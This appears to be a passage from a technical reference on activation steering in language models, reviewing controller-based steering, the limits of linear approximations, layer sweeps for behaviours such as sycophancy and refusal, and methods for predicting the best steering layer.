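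In ten runs of Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. With adversarial prompts or prompts in another language, the bound became looser, but the measured deviation remained stable. Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ from sampled runs, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for new prompts. The bound also assumes a controller that reacts to the whole deviation, whereas the steering rule reacts only to the part along $v_k$.

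The method, A-LQR, reduced toxic continuations in Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12% without lowering MMLU accuracy. To find out how much the Jacobians contribute, Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that measures each prompt's activations and has the same targets but uses no Jacobians. The comparison below uses highly toxic prompts, for which unsteered Llama-3-8B gave toxic continuations 39.7% of the time. Variety is the share of word pairs in the text that are distinct, so low values mean repetitive text. It was 0.69 without steering.

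| Target $\lambda$ | PID: toxic | PID: variety | A-LQR: toxic | A-LQR: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.72 | 19.2% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 7.6% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.19 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | – | – | 1.3% | 0.55 |

The same $\lambda$ has different effects in the two methods, so comparing settings with similar toxicity is fairer. For mild steering, PID was better, with 15.0% toxic text at a variety of 0.72, against 13.2% at 0.61 for A-LQR. Reducing toxicity to about 1% removed most of the variety with PID but not with A-LQR. In the two Gemma models, however, PID reached about 1% toxicity with slightly more varied text than A-LQR. Jacobians therefore helped with strong steering in some models but were not always necessary.

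Skifstad and colleagues also tested the original PID method, whose vectors are fixed in advance. It did not reduce toxicity in Qwen2.5-14B, where 3.5% of the text was toxic, compared with 3.3% without steering. Their own version, which measures activations as the model runs, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Measuring the actual activation may therefore matter more than the form of the controller.

### Over what size of edit does the linear model hold?

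Some papers call a model "locally linear" when a matrix computed for one input reproduces the model's output for that input, but such a matrix can be poor at predicting how the output responds to a change. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reproduces the output almost exactly by holding the model's nonlinear parts fixed at the values they take for that input. Similarly, holding one factor of $x^2$ at 3 gives $3\cdot x$, which is exact at $x=3$. At $x=4$ it gives 12, while the ordinary derivative at 3 predicts 15 and the true value is 16.

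A Jacobian predicts the later layers' response only for small enough edits, including tiny edits inside an activation plateau. Its predictions become inaccurate near the plateau's edge, which random directions in GPT-2 small reached at a relative strength of about 0.84. Most steering vectors probably reach the edge at a lower relative strength, but no comparable figure is known for them.

The error of a linear model depends on the number of layers it covers as well as the size of the edit. In the 30-layer plateau calculation earlier in this reference, each layer moved a point slightly towards the nearer end of a line. For an edit that covers 60% of the line, the derivative at the starting point underestimates the change after one layer by 21%. After 30 layers, it predicts a change of 0.0007 when the true change is 0.99. Skifstad and colleagues linearise one block at a time and measure the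 activation again before the next edit, so they can stay close to the more accurate one-layer case. Power Steering linearises many layers at once (25 in the earlier Qwen3-14B test), but it uses the result only to choose a direction and then tests the vector at full strength.

MELBO's results also suggest that useful steering goes beyond the linear range. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that random vectors of the same length as the learned ones usually cause only an uninteresting rephrasing, if they change the text at all. That alone doesn't prove nonlinearity, because a Jacobian with a few large singular values would also respond weakly to random vectors. But *Deep Causal Transcoding* chooses a length at which the linear prediction fails. It adds random vectors of increasing length, compares the true change ten layers later with the Jacobian's prediction,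 and stops when the total squared error reaches a fixed value. The same value gave good steering strengths in several models with about 7 billion parameters. The reasoning, as with plateaus, is that a feature takes effect only past a threshold, so an edit with a purely linear effect may not have activated any feature.

Nobody appears to have tested both descriptions on the same model, layer and steering vectors. Plateau studies vary the size of an edit but rarely compare the result with a Jacobian, while Skifstad and colleagues measured linearisation error without looking for plateaus. The calibration in *Deep Causal Transcoding* comes closest, but it uses random directions, which tend to stay on a plateau longer than feature directions. Running the same procedure along steering vectors, and recording the linearisation error at each length, would show whether the strengths people use lie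 inside the linear range, at the edge of a plateau or beyond it.

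## At which layers does steering work in practice?

Most people choose a steering layer by running a layer sweep, without computing any Jacobians. They steer at one layer after another and keep the layer that works best. The model, target behaviour, test questions and choice of steered tokens stay the same, but each layer usually gets its own vector.

Raj tested different layers and steering strengths in four chat models for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for quick rewards. Raj first steered at every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1 to find where the two runs differed most in the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. Raj then tried eight strengths at each of nine layers centred on that one, and chose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. At the final strengths, steering shifted the probability by an average of 0.125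 on the questions used for tuning and 0.124 on new ones, so the tuning had not just exploited noise.

### How the measurement can move the best layer

The way a sweep sets the steering strength can change which layer looks best. Here is an example with made-up numbers for a 32-layer model whose activations get longer with depth:

| Layer | Activation length | Effect per unit of relative strength | Effect of a vector of length 3 | Effect at relative strength 0.3 |
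|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A steering vector with a fixed length of 3 has the largest effect on next-token probabilities at layer 4, but there it is 60% as long as the activation. If this model's text becomes incoherent above 50%, a judge who reads whole answers will reject layer 4 and prefer layer 12. When the vector's length is instead the same fraction of the activation's length at every layer, layer 20 has the largest effect. Contrastive vectors at their natural length usually fall between these two conventions, since they tend to be longer where activations are longer.

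A judge that scores whole answers can give nonsense a high score. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered Gemma-2-9B-IT so strongly towards corrigibility that it kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge, another language model, still gave the answer +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers therefore discarded every combination of layer and strength that made more than a few of the 32 test answers disfluent. This left no usable strength at eight of the 22 layers for one behaviour and one type of vector in Llama-3.1-8B.

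The measured effect of an edit can also depend on the test. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B in two kinds of test. In one, the model read a conversation and answered yes or no to whether the assistant in it had behaved in a certain way. In the other, it wrote its own reply, which a second model scored from 1 to 10. At a strength of 1, a sycophancy vector made the model less likely to call a conversation sycophantic, yet the sycophancy score of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.7, though those replies scored only 2.9 for coherence. A deception vector changed the yes-or-no answers on new kinds of conversation but hardly changed what the model wrote.

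Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers with the yes-or-no test, which may favour lower layers. They steered only the conversation's tokens and read the answer at a later, unsteered token. The edit could reach that token only through attention, so it had to be applied before the layer where the token stops taking in information from the conversation.

Raj chose layers using multiple-choice questions with two options, then tested the same settings on free text. Sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 with positive steering and 1.35 with negative steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Vectors meant to increase refusal reduced it slightly. The best layer for steering multiple-choice answers may therefore not be the best for steering free text.

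Small test sets make comparisons between layers noisy. The multiple-choice tests of Hundia and colleagues have 50 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, and a small lead over a neighbouring layer is weak evidence that a layer is better.

### Where the middle-layer rule comes from

In 2023, Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, which has 48, and checked whether the continuation contained a wedding-related word. The vector already worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, an eighth of the way up, and then declined in effect. At layer 6, more than 90% of continuations contained such a word, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues nevertheless wrote that steering works best at the middle layers, as they expected from earlier work.

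Counting words doesn't penalise incoherent text, which may have made steering at early layers look more effective than it was. Adding the vector at the start of the prompt probably mattered too, since it could affect later tokens only through attention.

Panickssery and colleagues provided better support for the rule. They tested each layer of two Llama 2 chat models, adding the vector to every token after the prompt with multipliers of −1 and +1. In the 7B model, the effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 for all seven behaviours. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15 of 40. These layers are 35% to 41% of the way up, somewhat below the middle.

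They also plotted the activations for contrasting answers. In the lower layers, the points clustered only by answer letter. About a third of the way up, the points began to cluster by behaviour as well. For refusal in the 7B model, this happened suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

Later researchers have sometimes used the rule to choose which layers to search. Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found weaker effects elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best multiple-choice layers were between 11 and 18 for four behaviours and layer 20 for sycophancy. Their search would have missed any better layer below 10. In the same model, Bajwa and Poesio found the strongest effects at layers 6 to 10 for two of their three behaviours, although their yes-or-no test may have contributed to that result.

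### Newer results by task

In three of the models Raj studied, the best layers for steering all seven behaviours lay between 34% and 50% of depth. In Qwen2.5 7B, they lay between 61% and 68%. Hundia and colleagues found the best layers of Qwen3.5-9B between layers 11 and 18, much as in Llama, so the later range isn't a fixed trait of Qwen models.

The best layer for one behaviour can also depend on the vector and how its effect is scored. For refusal, Raj chose layer 13 in Llama 3.1 and Mistral and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. Azizi and colleagues, who removed the sharpest directions from their vectors and scored only the first word of the answer, found that the best refusal layers were 10 in Llama, 8 in Mistral and 20 in Qwen. When they steered Qwen at layer 20, the wrong word was more likely than the right one on 71% of inputs. The wrong word may already have been more likely on some of these inputs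 before steering, but a layer can be clearly the best in a sweep and still work poorly.

**Reasoning.** The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning raised accuracy by similar amounts at very different depths. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a whole model by reinforcement learning, then trained fixed vectors to make the original model imitate it. Adding one vector at each of 16 layers, usually layers 5 to 20, recovered over 85% of the trained model's improvement on most tasks.

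In the single-layer experiments, vectors in the lower and middle layers worked well, but vectors near the output did not. The vectors near the output stopped improving early in training, even though their gradients were about as large as those in earlier layers. The two studies' results may differ because a vector trained directly for reward can exploit shortcuts, as the last-layer vector in Sinii and colleagues' experiments did by promoting the word "To". Training a vector to imitate another model token by token allows fewer such shortcuts.

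**Images.** *Line of Sight* reports steering experiments on LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that answers questions about images. The experimenters made 50 vectors, each from two randomly chosen object classes, and added them to the image tokens. When steered towards "pizza", the model described a photo of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. Earlier layers gave a better trade-off between steering and coherence than later ones.

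In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used vectors extracted from text to steer image generation in three models. The text vectors did best, relative to vectors extracted from images, around the middle layers of all three models.

The role of the steered tokens could explain the difference. In LLaVA-Next, the image tokens are part of the input, and by layer 12 later text tokens mostly no longer attend to them. In the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, the steered tokens are the ones being generated, so the vector can change the prediction at its own position even if no other token attends to that position.

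*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on tasks with single-word answers, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. It used function vectors, which are built from attention-head outputs, and task vectors, which replace an activation with one recorded while the model reads five worked examples. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Shih and colleagues had found that function vectors worked best about a quarter of the way up in two models, but that result evidently doesn't generalise.

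The table lists the main sweeps. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, and gains in probability or accuracy are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Model (layers) | Best layers | Depth | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | GPT-2-XL (48) | 6 | 13% | wedding words in over 90% of texts, up from 2% | Turner and colleagues |
| Seven behaviours | Llama 2 13B Chat (40) | 14–15 | 35–38% | +0.17 probability (at layer 13) | Panickssery and colleagues |
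| Seven behaviours | Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | 11–13 | 34–41% | +0.17 probability | Raj |
| Seven behaviours | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 12–16 | 38–50% | +0.09 probability | Raj |
| Seven behaviours | Mistral 7B (32) | 13–15 | 41–47% | +0.16 probability | Raj |
| Seven behaviours | Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 17–19 | 61–68% | +0.08 probability | Raj |
| Five behaviours | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 11–20 | 34–63% | +0.25 accuracy | Hundia and colleagues |
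| Awareness of high stakes | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 6–10 | 19–31% | judged score up from 4.1 to 7.5 out of 10 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Reasoning | five models | low to middle | – | over 85% of the trained model's gain on most tasks (16 layers steered) | Cai and colleagues |
| Image classes | LLaVA-Next 7B (32) | early to middle | – | weaker at later layers | *Line of Sight* |
| Single-word answers | up to 36 models | no common range | – | at least 90% of five-example accuracy in 52% of cases | Da Silva and colleagues |

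The effects are only roughly comparable. Raj, for example, excluded strengths that damaged other abilities too much, while Hundia and colleagues used whichever strength gave the highest accuracy.

### Results that don't carry over

Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks. They tried to make a model with no worked examples as accurate as it was with five. With standard settings and the best layer for each case, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over strengths and numbers of attention heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations.

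Even these figures are optimistic, because they use the best result on the test words themselves. Some models did not respond at any layer. The researchers checked whether architecture explained this, including the number of layers and attention heads, but found no clear pattern. They did not test contrastive behaviour vectors, which might be more reliable.

The best layer can vary even between prompts for the same model. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using the best layer for each input increased the steering effect by 55% on average. This gain is an upper limit because it requires knowing the best layer for each input in advance.

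### Steering a block of layers

If several neighbouring layers work about equally well, one option is to steer them all. Bajwa and Poesio found the effect spread over neighbouring layers, so they steered five at once, each with its own vector. They chose the block with the largest sum of single-layer effects, which was layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for sycophancy and high-stakes awareness.

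Skip connections make such a spread likely, because they carry a vector added at one layer to the next almost unchanged. Vectors added at neighbouring layers therefore accumulate. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each vector so that adding it at strength 1 to the average activation without the behaviour gives the average activation with it. Steering five layers at strength 1 could therefore move the activation about five times that distance.

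This may be why the text became incoherent so quickly. With the difference-of-means vector for sycophancy, coherence on mathematics questions fell from 9.2 out of 10 at strength 0.5 to 4.2 at strength 1 and 1.0 at strength 2. Zeng and colleagues also found that steering a block of neighbouring layers had a stronger effect than steering a single layer. Part of that advantage may come from making a larger edit. A fairer test would keep the total strength constant, for example by giving each of five layers a fifth of it.

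### Why the middle layers often win

One explanation for weak steering at early layers is that the model has not yet represented the concept there. This fits the plots by Panickssery and colleagues, in which behaviours became distinguishable shortly before the best steering layers. But it explains why early layers are bad places to extract a vector, not to add one. Panickssery and colleagues' layer-13 vector also worked when added at earlier layers.

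McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Their vectors came from a dictionary of features learned at layer 50, but steering at layer 33 gave better text. They acknowledge that they chose the layer after seeing results, which could have introduced bias. Trained vectors, which don't depend on what the model already represents at a layer, also work at very early layers.

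Another explanation is that too few layers remain above a late injection to turn the vector into something useful. McKenzie and colleagues suspected this, and Cai and colleagues tested a version of it. They replaced the fixed vector at late layers with one whose strength depended on each token's activation:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + b\,\sigma(a\cdot h_\ell).$$

Here $b$ is the steering direction, $a$ is a second learned vector, and the function $\sigma$ turns the match between $a$ and the activation into a strength. Scaling the vector this way improved the results at all four late layers tested. A fixed vector with the same number of trainable parameters did not, so the benefit came from adjusting the strength for each token. At late layers, most of the learned strengths were close to 0 or 1, so the vector was nearly off for some tokens and almost fully on for others. When the vector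 is added at an earlier layer, the later blocks can presumably make this distinction, but few blocks remain after a late layer.

The last explanation is that the sweeps compared unequal strengths, which can make late layers look worse than they are. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering with learned features stopped working at 92% of the depth of Gemma-2-2B, and attributes this to the longer activations there. At 86% of the depth of Gemma-2-9B, most features needed a higher strength than the experiment covered.

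However, the middle-layer peak remains when the strengths are equal. Raj steered at seven depths from 25% to 75%, each at a relative strength of 0.20, and measured how much the vector for one behaviour changed the other six. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. These were side effects, so the result shows that reach can peak near the middle, but not where intended steering works best. Random-network theory doesn't predict such a peak, because in the simple model with steady growth, reach at equal relative strength only rises or only falls as the injection layer moves up.

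Unequal strength also can't explain the late failures that Cai and colleagues saw, because training could adjust the length of each vector. It can't explain why setting LLaVA-Next's image tokens to zero after layer 12 had little effect either, because that edit is as large as the activations themselves.

The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary contrastive vectors do poorly in early layers mainly because those layers are poor sources for the vectors, and that fixed vectors do poorly near the output mainly because little computation remains. This does not explain why Qwen2.5 7B responded best at 61% to 68% of its depth, when three models of similar size did so at 34% to 50%. It may form the relevant concepts later. Plotting its activations layer by layer, as Panickssery and colleagues did for Llama 2, would be a simple way to check.

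## Can the right layer be predicted before steering?

Testing eight strengths at each of 32 layers takes 256 rounds of steering, and the best setting for one behaviour may not suit another. A quick measurement that identified the right layer in advance would avoid most of this work. Several measurements can narrow the search, but the best-documented one works for single-word answers and would probably be misleading for open-ended text.

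### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes three measurements per layer, together called the Linear Accessibility Profile. They apply to prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", whose answer is "France".

The first is the accuracy of the logit lens. For $N$ prompts with correct answers $t_i$,

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max\,W_U\,\mathrm N\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big)=t_i\Big].$$

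This is the share of prompts that the model would answer correctly if it skipped every block above layer $\ell$.

For the second, Billa trains a small two-layer network to correct the activation before it reaches the unembedding. The accuracy after this correction is $A_{\text{mlp}}$, and the probe gap is $\Delta=A_{\text{mlp}}-A_{\text{lin}}$. Billa takes a large gap as evidence that the activation contains the answer in a form the unembedding can't yet use.

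The third, $\lambda$, measures sensitivity to small random perturbations:

$$\lambda(\ell)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert f(h_\ell+\eta\,\varepsilon_k)-f(h_\ell)\rVert}{\eta},\qquad \eta=0.01\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert.$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the computation up to the logits, and the $\varepsilon_k$ are ten random directions of length one.

Billa distinguishes three cases. If $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is low, the model has not represented the answer yet, and no steering method should work. If $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is high but $A_{\text{lin}}$ is low, difference-of-means vectors should fail, but nonlinear methods might work. If $A_{\text{lin}}$ is high, difference-of-means vectors should work.

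In Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15 for all five groups of tasks and then rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The trained network did well much earlier, reaching 91% at layer 5 for sequences such as the days of the week. But with 2.4 million parameters, this network might compute some answers itself from the words in the prompt, so a high $A_{\text{mlp}}$ doesn't prove that Gemma has already computed them.

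### How well the profile predicts steering

To test the profile, Billa picked a target answer for each group of prompts and computed a difference-of-means vector between prompts with that answer and the rest. Adding this vector to the model's activations on the other prompts should raise the probability of the target answer. The steering effect is the size of this increase.

| Comparison | Correlation |
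|---|---|
| Peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ and largest effect, across up to 24 concept families in each of five models | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| The same, only families with peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| The same, in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 to 0.93 |
| $A_{\text{lin}}$ and effect, across the layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 |
| $\lambda$ and effect, across the same layers | −0.71 |
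| $A_{\text{lin}}$ and effect, across the same layers, controlling for layer number | 0.51 |

The first three rows concern which concepts respond to steering at all. Each family has two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, and all families use similarly balanced prompts. Among less uniform groups of tasks, the correlation was only 0.18. The high correlations in these rows come partly from concepts that the logit lens never reads correctly and that steering never moves. Without those concepts, the two smaller figures are based on 9 and 12 families, too few for statistical significance, while the larger models still show a strong relationship. Steering can also have little effect when $A_{\text{lin}}$ is fairly high. For odd and even numbers, $A_{\text{lin}}$ peaked at 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point because the vector pointed more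 strongly towards thousands of other tokens than towards the target.

Depth confounds the test of whether $A_{\text{lin}}$ predicts the right layer, because both $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect are near zero in the lower layers and rise towards the top. Controlling for layer number removes only a straight-line trend, so two otherwise unrelated quantities that both stayed at zero until layer 18 and then rose would still be strongly correlated.

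A fixed late layer is therefore the comparison to beat. In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the target's probability by these amounts:

| Task | Best layer | Layer with highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Always layer 24 | Layer chosen by a trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
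| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always using layer 24 does nearly as well as the profile. The profile's column also leaves out the last layer, where $A_{\text{lin}}$ for geography was highest and steering had almost no effect. Billa treats this layer as an anomaly. At the output of the last block, the logit lens is the model's own prediction, so the two should be equally accurate, but for geography the lens scored 28% and the model 60%. Either the layer labelled 25 is not the final output or something went wrong in the measurement.

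Selecting layers with the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, gave worse choices for four of the five tasks. For arithmetic, steering at the selected layer gave no gain.

### What the result for λ means

Billa interprets a high $\lambda$ as a sign of an unstable layer where steering has unpredictable effects. However, $\lambda$ divides the change in the logits by the absolute size of the perturbation, which makes it depend on activation length. Suppose a perturbation of 1% changes the logits by the same amount, say 50, at two layers with activations of length 10 and 100:

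| Activation length | Size of a 1% perturbation | Change in the logits | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The two layers are equally sensitive to an edit of a given relative strength, but $\lambda$ is ten times lower at the second. The random-network model gives this result when its response ratio $c$ is 1. So $\lambda$ would fall as activation norms grow, even if relative sensitivity never changed. Since the steering effect rises with depth in these tasks, it would correlate negatively with $\lambda$ even if instability had no link to failed steering. Billa reports a depth-controlled correlation only for $A_{\text{lin}}$.

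A rough check suggests that the distortion is large. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, $\lambda$ fell by 41%, from 699 at layer 22 to 415 at layer 24. *Look Before You Steer* gives activation lengths of about 75 and 188 at these layers in the instruction-tuned version. With those lengths, a 1% perturbation would change the logits by about 520 at layer 22 and 780 at layer 24, so relative sensitivity would have risen by half. The lengths come from a different version of the model and different prompts, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the two measures move in opposite directions.

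At layer 25, $\lambda$ jumped to 1,469 and steering for arithmetic failed. This favours $\lambda$, but layer 25 is also the layer with the puzzling accuracy figures. Multiplying $\lambda$ by the activation length at every layer and repeating the analysis would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Why single-token tasks favour late layers

Billa explains the success of $A_{\text{lin}}$ by treating the model's readout as roughly linear, so that adding a vector adds that vector's own logits. This describes only the direct path. The three-block toy network shows where that goes wrong. Adding $(2,0)$ changes the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" as follows:

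| Where the vector goes in | Logit lens predicts | Jacobian predicts | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| before block 1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| after block 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| after block 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The logit lens gets the sign wrong at the first position and is exact at the last, so a predictor based on it should work best for vectors that act near the output. Billa's tasks favor such vectors because success means raising the probability of one token at one position.

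For reasoning, the same approach would choose some of the worst layers. Cai and colleagues passed their trained vectors through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Vectors from the lower and middle layers improved reasoning most, but they gave a distribution over the vocabulary about as spread out as that of a random direction, and their top tokens were meaningless word fragments. From around layer 26, the top tokens included "Wait", "But" and "perhaps", which clearly relate to reasoning, but these vectors worked less well. This is presumably because a model should write "Wait" only at some points, and a fixed vector makes it more likely everywhere.

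Billa's own tests show a similar contrast between facts and behaviour. Adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", but adding it at the middle layer had no effect. The published examples use a strength of 1, so a stronger vector might have worked there. For refusal in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa replaced logit-lens accuracy with a measure of how well the vector separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering was effective from layer 8 upwards, which includes the middle layer.

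### Measuring the contrast instead

For open-ended behaviour, a more promising approach is to look at the examples used to build the vector. If the differences between contrasting examples all point the same way at some layer, their average is a well-defined direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure this as the average cosine similarity between pairs of differences at the last prompt token, which they call prompt-boundary alignment. If $\hat\delta_1,\dots,\hat\delta_N$ are the differences scaled to length one and $A$ is their alignment, then

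$$\Big\lVert\frac1N\sum_i\hat\delta_i\Big\rVert^2=\frac1N+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)A\approx A.$$

With an alignment of 0.25, for example, the average is half as long as the individual differences, because the rest cancels out.

They tested 20 concepts, from apathy to an obsession with cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. A language model judged the steered text. An automatic search over layers and strengths needed 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found. When the search covered only the 15 best-aligned layers, it needed 8.2 trials, and the final score hardly changed on average. Some of this reduction may come simply from searching fewer layers, so searching only the middle layers would be a useful comparison.

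The shortcut noticeably reduced the best score in 8 of 60 cases, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. This happened mainly when alignment at the last prompt token had little relation to alignment during the answer. Both alignments can be measured before steering, so Robertson and colleagues recommend searching more layers when the two have little relation.

Alignment also doesn't capture one reason some concepts are hard to steer. Different pairs of prompts may give similar directions for the same question, but different directions across questions. Robertson and colleagues divide the agreement within questions by the overall alignment and call the ratio granularity. Concepts with higher granularity tended to take longer to tune (correlation 0.44) and reach lower scores (−0.46).

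The model's response to a prompt that asks for the behaviour may also help predict the right layer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how much each layer adds to the activations because of such a prompt. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, the layer that earlier work had chosen for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. This would make sense if a steering vector works best once the model has finished writing the instruction into the residual stream. But the match was found after the fact, and accepting either of two adjacent layers makes a match more likely.

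Linear probe accuracy has a mixed record as a guide to the best steering layer. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), probes separated preferred from rejected answers best at layer 12, which was also the best layer in a full sweep of trained steering adapters. Billa's probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, and using it to select a layer for the sequence task gave one that was nearly useless for steering. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe separated the same groups as the steering vector, 93% is unimpressive, because always guessing "no" would have been right 98% of the time. Probe accuracy can help to choose a layer only when it varies between layers and the groups are balanced.

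Other methods use separation to rule out layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers only at layers where the vector classifies its own training examples with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7. *Selective Steering* (2026) requires the average positive and negative examples to lie on opposite sides of zero along a chosen direction. This condition depends on the position of zero, so averages of 0.1 and −0.1 would pass even though averages of 5 and 3, which are much farther apart, would fail.

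### Unstable scores

LayerNavigator automatically chooses where to steer by adding two scores at each layer: how well the positive and negative examples separate, and how consistently their differences follow the steering vector. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether its choice is robust to small changes in the examples. They replaced words with synonyms or altered characters, searching for changes that weakened steering while roughly preserving the meaning. They then rebuilt the vectors and reran LayerNavigator.

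The paper's summary gives 17 as the largest shift in the chosen layer, but the detailed results include average shifts of 20 for one model. For difference-of-means vectors, the table shows how many layers LayerNavigator's choice was from the best layer found in a full search, for religion-following, conscientiousness and self-improvement, in that order.

| Model | Original examples | Altered examples |
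|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1.3, 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1, 1, 2 | 8.7, 15, 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1, 23, 1 | 4, 5, 18.7 |

On the original examples, LayerNavigator's choice was usually very close, but it once missed by 23 layers. With other kinds of vectors, large misses on the original examples were more common in the two bigger models. Deliberately harmful rewording is a harsher test than ordinary variation, and a distance in layers doesn't measure how much of the steering effect is lost. Still, a method whose choice can shift by half the model's depth after minor edits needs checking against actual steering. Le and Le studied only LayerNavigator, so it is unclear whether prompt-boundary alignment, which is similar to LayerNavigator's consistency score, is equally fragile.

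### Feature geometry predicts strength

Each feature learned by a sparse autoencoder has a direction, and measuring how many close neighbours that direction has requires no text. *Look Before You Steer* reports that features with many close neighbours need less steering strength to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. This may be because adding one feature also partly activates its neighbours. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about three times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

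The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at 48% of the depth of Gemma-2-9B and −0.33 at 86%. In Gemma-2-2B, it was −0.29 at 77% of depth and −0.51 at 85%, but no longer significant at 92%, where the text often became incoherent. The relationship weakens near the output, though not steadily. Crowding can be used to rank features within a layer by the strength they need, but it hardly predicts the strength itself. These results don't show that the layer with the most crowded features is the best place to steer.

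### A different layer for each prompt

The best layer to steer varies between prompts, so no single layer per behaviour is right for all of them. *Where to Steer*, by Gadgil, Lin and Lee, trains a small network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarises its meaning. The training labels come from steering the model at every layer on each training prompt.

Across 13 behaviours, the predicted layers increased the average effect of contrastive vectors by 19% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 12% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared with the best fixed layer. Choosing each prompt's layer with hindsight would have produced roughly three times that gain in Llama and seven times in Qwen. The share of prompts that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The gains persisted when the researchers added text that encouraged or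 discouraged the behaviour.

The predictor was only moderately accurate, but a second-best layer can still be better than a fixed one. Most of the computation goes into sweeping all layers for every training prompt, so the predictor makes better use of a sweep but doesn't replace it. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to several layers at once. It also uses a second classifier to predict whether the answer should be yes or no, so some of the benefit may come from predicting the answer. The study includes a control for this.

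### No prediction from propagation theory yet

No published study appears to predict the best steering layer from mean-field theory or Lyapunov exponents. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses the most similar vocabulary. It feeds a model's output back into its input and uses steering vectors to study when this loop becomes chaotic. The vectors' norms are at most about 13% of the activations' norms, and chaos can occur without steering. The paper studies how the loop behaves over many passes, which doesn't determine which layer to steer within one pass.

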